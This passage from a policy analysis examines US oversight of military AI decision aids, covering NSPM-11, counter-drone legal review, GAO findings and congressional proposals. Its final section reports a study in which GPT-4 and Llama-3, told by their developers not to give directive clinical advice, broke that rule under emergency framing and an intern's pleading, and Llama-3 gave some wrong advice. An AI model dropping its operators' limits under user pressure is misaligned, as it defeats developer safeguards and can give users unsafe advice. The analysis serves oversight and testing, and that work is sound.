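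The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, requires an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was due by 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published it by mid-November. The memorandum also replaced National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security.

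The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for "rigorous" testing. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It keeps commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties and orders defense and intelligence officials to draw up standard testing methods. None of these requirements specifies how software should present a recommendation, and the officials who must carry them out belong to the agencies that will use the software.

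### Legal reviews, testing and voluntary principles

Military lawyers review new weapons for compliance with the law of war, and the Red Cross wants them to review some decision aids too. The Pentagon's approach to counter-drone equipment is narrower. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review under a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the same memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.

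Under the memo, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The second requirement is reasonable, since soldiers can die waiting for a system that works. But the memo requires the official who wants to stop a system to justify that decision, whereas the maker of a medical device that needs clearance has to make its case before selling it. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had issued a corrected version, so some of these details may have changed.

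Operational testing checks whether a system works in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees it for major programs and reports the results, but other officials decide whether to field the system. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

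The Pentagon does have principles that reach decision aids. In 2021 it set out six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials on 10 AI projects whether they followed the tenets. The projects included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the answers, which the GAO published in October:

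- Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.
- Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations.
- Four reported that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to measure compliance across the department, and some were at an early stage. The more basic weakness is that nobody has to comply. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about the tenets had authority to fill 10 positions in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026.

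### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has so far legislated more about weapons than about advice. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The provision also deals with legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Notification lets Congress object but does not by itself stop a deployment. LawAI, a research institute, says in a commentary that the act also contains a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. The framework's title does not limit it to weapons, so it may be more relevant to decision aids.

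The proposals for 2027 would go further. The House Armed Services Committee's draft called for guidelines on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this would include software for operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations. The guidelines would therefore cover the first three tools in the table of examples, but the Pentagon would write them, so they would not create an outside regulator. A separate section of the draft would set up a program to report, track and fix AI incidents, much as device makers must report injuries.

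The Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. As introduced (U.S. Senate, 2026), the bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" being developed or fielded, as well as autonomous weapons. Before prototyping or formal development, a senior Pentagon research official would have to verify that the design lets commanders, operators and analysts exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The mention of analysts suggests that the sponsors had decision aids in mind.

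The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's version would also require systems to record target selection data and logic. These records would help with Criterion 4 if users could see them before deciding, but otherwise they would help only investigators. The operational test office would have to check that systems work against adversaries who adapt, and it would have less money to do so if Congress accepts the proposed cut.

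Another U.S. Senate (2026) bill, published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, lists "military decision support in time-sensitive operations" among high-consequence uses of AI. Of the proposals, it comes closest to the FDA's treatment of urgent decisions, because it singles out advice by the time available rather than the number of options.

None of these proposals was law by mid-November 2026. The House had passed its defense bill 216–212 in July, but the Senate had not begun debating its own, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact one by 3 January 2027, both bills will expire and a Congress led by Democrats will start again.

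| Review | Who conducts it and when | Does it cover decision aids? | Can it stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | An agency outside the developer, before sale for many devices | Medical ones only | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior defense officials, before development and fielding | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes, but the deputy secretary can waive most of the review |
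| Legal review | Military lawyers, before use | Unclear if the software is not a weapon | It can block a weapon, but counter-drone refusals go to higher officials |
| Operational testing | A Pentagon test office, for major programs | If they belong to such a program | No, it reports to those who decide |
| Responsible AI tenets | Project teams, during development and use | Yes | No |
| Senate proposal for 2027 | A Pentagon research official before prototyping, then the test office | Apparently yes | Probably, if the official refuses to verify the design |

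Every military reviewer in the table works for the department that wants the software. Some are independent of the team that built it, which may be enough to find a technical fault but is less likely to be enough if the secretary has told the whole department to move faster. One Senate provision would reduce even that independence. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the provision would give a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority to conduct operational tests.

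The FDA is also part of the executive branch, so its independence has limits. It changed its policy on single recommendations in 2026 without public comment. But outsiders can read that policy and challenge it. The agency denied a petition against its guidance in January 2025, and National Law Review notes the irony that it relaxed some of the same positions a year later. Few outsiders could similarly challenge targeting software if the department kept the software's design secret.

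### When one model can give a list or an order

The sorting so far assumes that each tool has a fixed form of output, but a large language model can give a staff officer a list or a single recommendation, depending on the question.

A developer might try to prevent this by telling the model to stay within the rule. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested that approach on GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024). They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorization and must not replace or direct a professional's judgment. They added that a specific diagnosis, treatment or directive would break the rule, especially in an emergency.

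Each model then received three requests. The first asked for preventive care advice. The second described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. In the third, the user pleaded for help as an intern who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each of five medical settings five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each request.

| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the rule | Llama-3 answers that broke the rule |
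|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

Even the results of zero need some qualification, because in four of its preventive care answers Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. Also, 25 answers without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 11%, at the 95% confidence level.

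The models date from May 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The experiment also cannot separate the number of options from urgency, because the researchers counted specific advice about an emergency as a violation. It does not show how often a model would name one drug when a doctor with plenty of time asked for a list.

Breaking the rule was sometimes right. GPT-4 advised giving epinephrine for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, when a list of alternatives would have wasted time. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but some of Llama-3's seem inappropriate. Their table shows that it recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats. Checking only the form of these answers would not have distinguished the good advice from the bad.

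For a military rule, the result means a reviewer could not classify a language model from one demonstration and would have to test how it responds to tired, frightened and impatient users. To show with 95% confidence that the model breaks the rule less than 1% of the time, the reviewer would need 299 consecutive answers without a failure, drawn from realistic requests. A headquarters that made 300 requests a day could still average up to three failures a day.

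The test would also go out of date. The June 2026 presidential memorandum directs agencies to revise their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. A planning assistant could keep the same name and screen while its underlying model changed, and the new model might respond differently to the same instructions.

A stronger safeguard is to enforce the format with ordinary software outside the model. The software could require at least two plans, with sources and assumptions for each, and refuse to display anything else. This would stop the model from giving an order in free text, but it could still produce a poor second plan in seconds to meet the requirement. An officer could also paste the plans into another chatbot and ask which to choose.

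Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need ways to authorize language models for general decision support, or to assess the company behind a model instead of every use. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to evaluate a model with so many uses. An army could simplify the evaluation by approving a model only for particular decisions, such as comparing supply routes when staff have a day to decide, and blocking it from the system that controls engagements. The reviewer could then test the model with its intended users, on the questions they would ask and in the time they would have.
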